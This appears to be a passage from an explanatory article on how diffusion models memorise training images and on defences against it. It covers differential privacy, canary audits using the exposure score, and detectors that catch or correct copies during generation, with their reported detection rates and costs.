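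Differentially private training protects against extraction, reconstruction and membership inference, but the strength of the protection depends on ε. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that privately trained diffusion models still leaked more about membership than privately trained GANs. Duplicates also weaken the guarantee, so at ε = 1, a picture that appears ten times is protected only as well as a single picture would be at ε = 10. The guarantee doesn't cover public images used for pretraining, so a developer who starts from a public model can inherit whatever that model memorised.

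### Canary audits

An audit with the random-noise canaries described earlier can show whether these measures worked. The developer ranks all the canaries, both added and held back, by the denoiser's error. The standard score is

exposure = log₂(number of canaries) − log₂(rank)

With 1,024 canaries, the one with the lowest error scores 10, and one in the middle of the ranking scores 1. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, inserting a canary more often didn't always raise its score, perhaps because some noise patterns are harder to learn.

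A high score in an audit is clear evidence of a leak, but the audit doesn't block attacks. The developer also has to plan it before training and accept some useless images in the data. A low score is only weak evidence of safety, because the audit uses random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, and a model may treat the two differently.

### Detecting and preventing copies during generation

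Once a model is in use, its operator can still watch for copies as it generates them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, measure how much the compressed code changes at each denoising step. Memorised prompts tend to push the denoiser unusually hard, and guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, magnifies the push. The detector computes

s = |‖change‖ − μ| / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change at that step for 50 ordinary prompts. If changes normally average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 16 scores 6 and raises the alarm.

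The new detector was tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 memorised and 500 ordinary prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 90.4% of the memorised prompts from one image per prompt and 99.2% from eight. An older detector by Wen and colleagues, which directly measures how strongly the prompt steers generation, caught 91.4% and 98.8%, so the two detect memorised prompts about equally well.

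Its advantage is that it can correct the picture without starting again. When the score gets too high, the program scales the code back to a normal size, with stricter limits if the signs of memorisation are strong. None of the corrected pictures scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image. The correction raised the time per picture from 1.744 to 1.757 seconds, while one rival method took more than 50 seconds.

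False alarms matter less here than in a system that refuses requests, because the user still gets a picture each time.

Kim and No change the padding for every prompt, without a detection step. Replacing the repeated end marker with an exclamation mark and setting the remaining end marker to zero cut the average similarity to the original memorised output to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. The fix suits models that pad prompts as Stable Diffusion v1.4 does, but is of little use for others.

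*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for models without prompts. It controls false alarms over the whole of generation, which is difficult when each picture is checked repeatedly. Eighteen independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would wrongly flag 60% of new pictures at least once.

To solve this, they record the highest score that each of 383 non-memorised pictures reaches at any step and set the threshold at the 365th smallest of these values. This keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% or below on average. In tests on a CIFAR-10 model, two versions of the detector had false positive rates of 4.4% and 5.0% and caught 99.8% and 99.6% of the copies, often well before generation finished.

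Those rates apply to clear cases, because Jing and colleagues counted pictures with a similarity above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as new, and left out everything in between. Training the detector also requires labelled examples of both kinds, so the operator must already have found some copies.

All these safeguards act on the output and leave the memorised images in the weights. They can stop a hosted service from returning known kinds of copies, but they don't prevent membership inference by someone who can measure the denoiser's error. Anyone with the weights can switch the safeguards off, or use the detector to find the prompts most likely to yield a training image, much as Webster's one-step score does.
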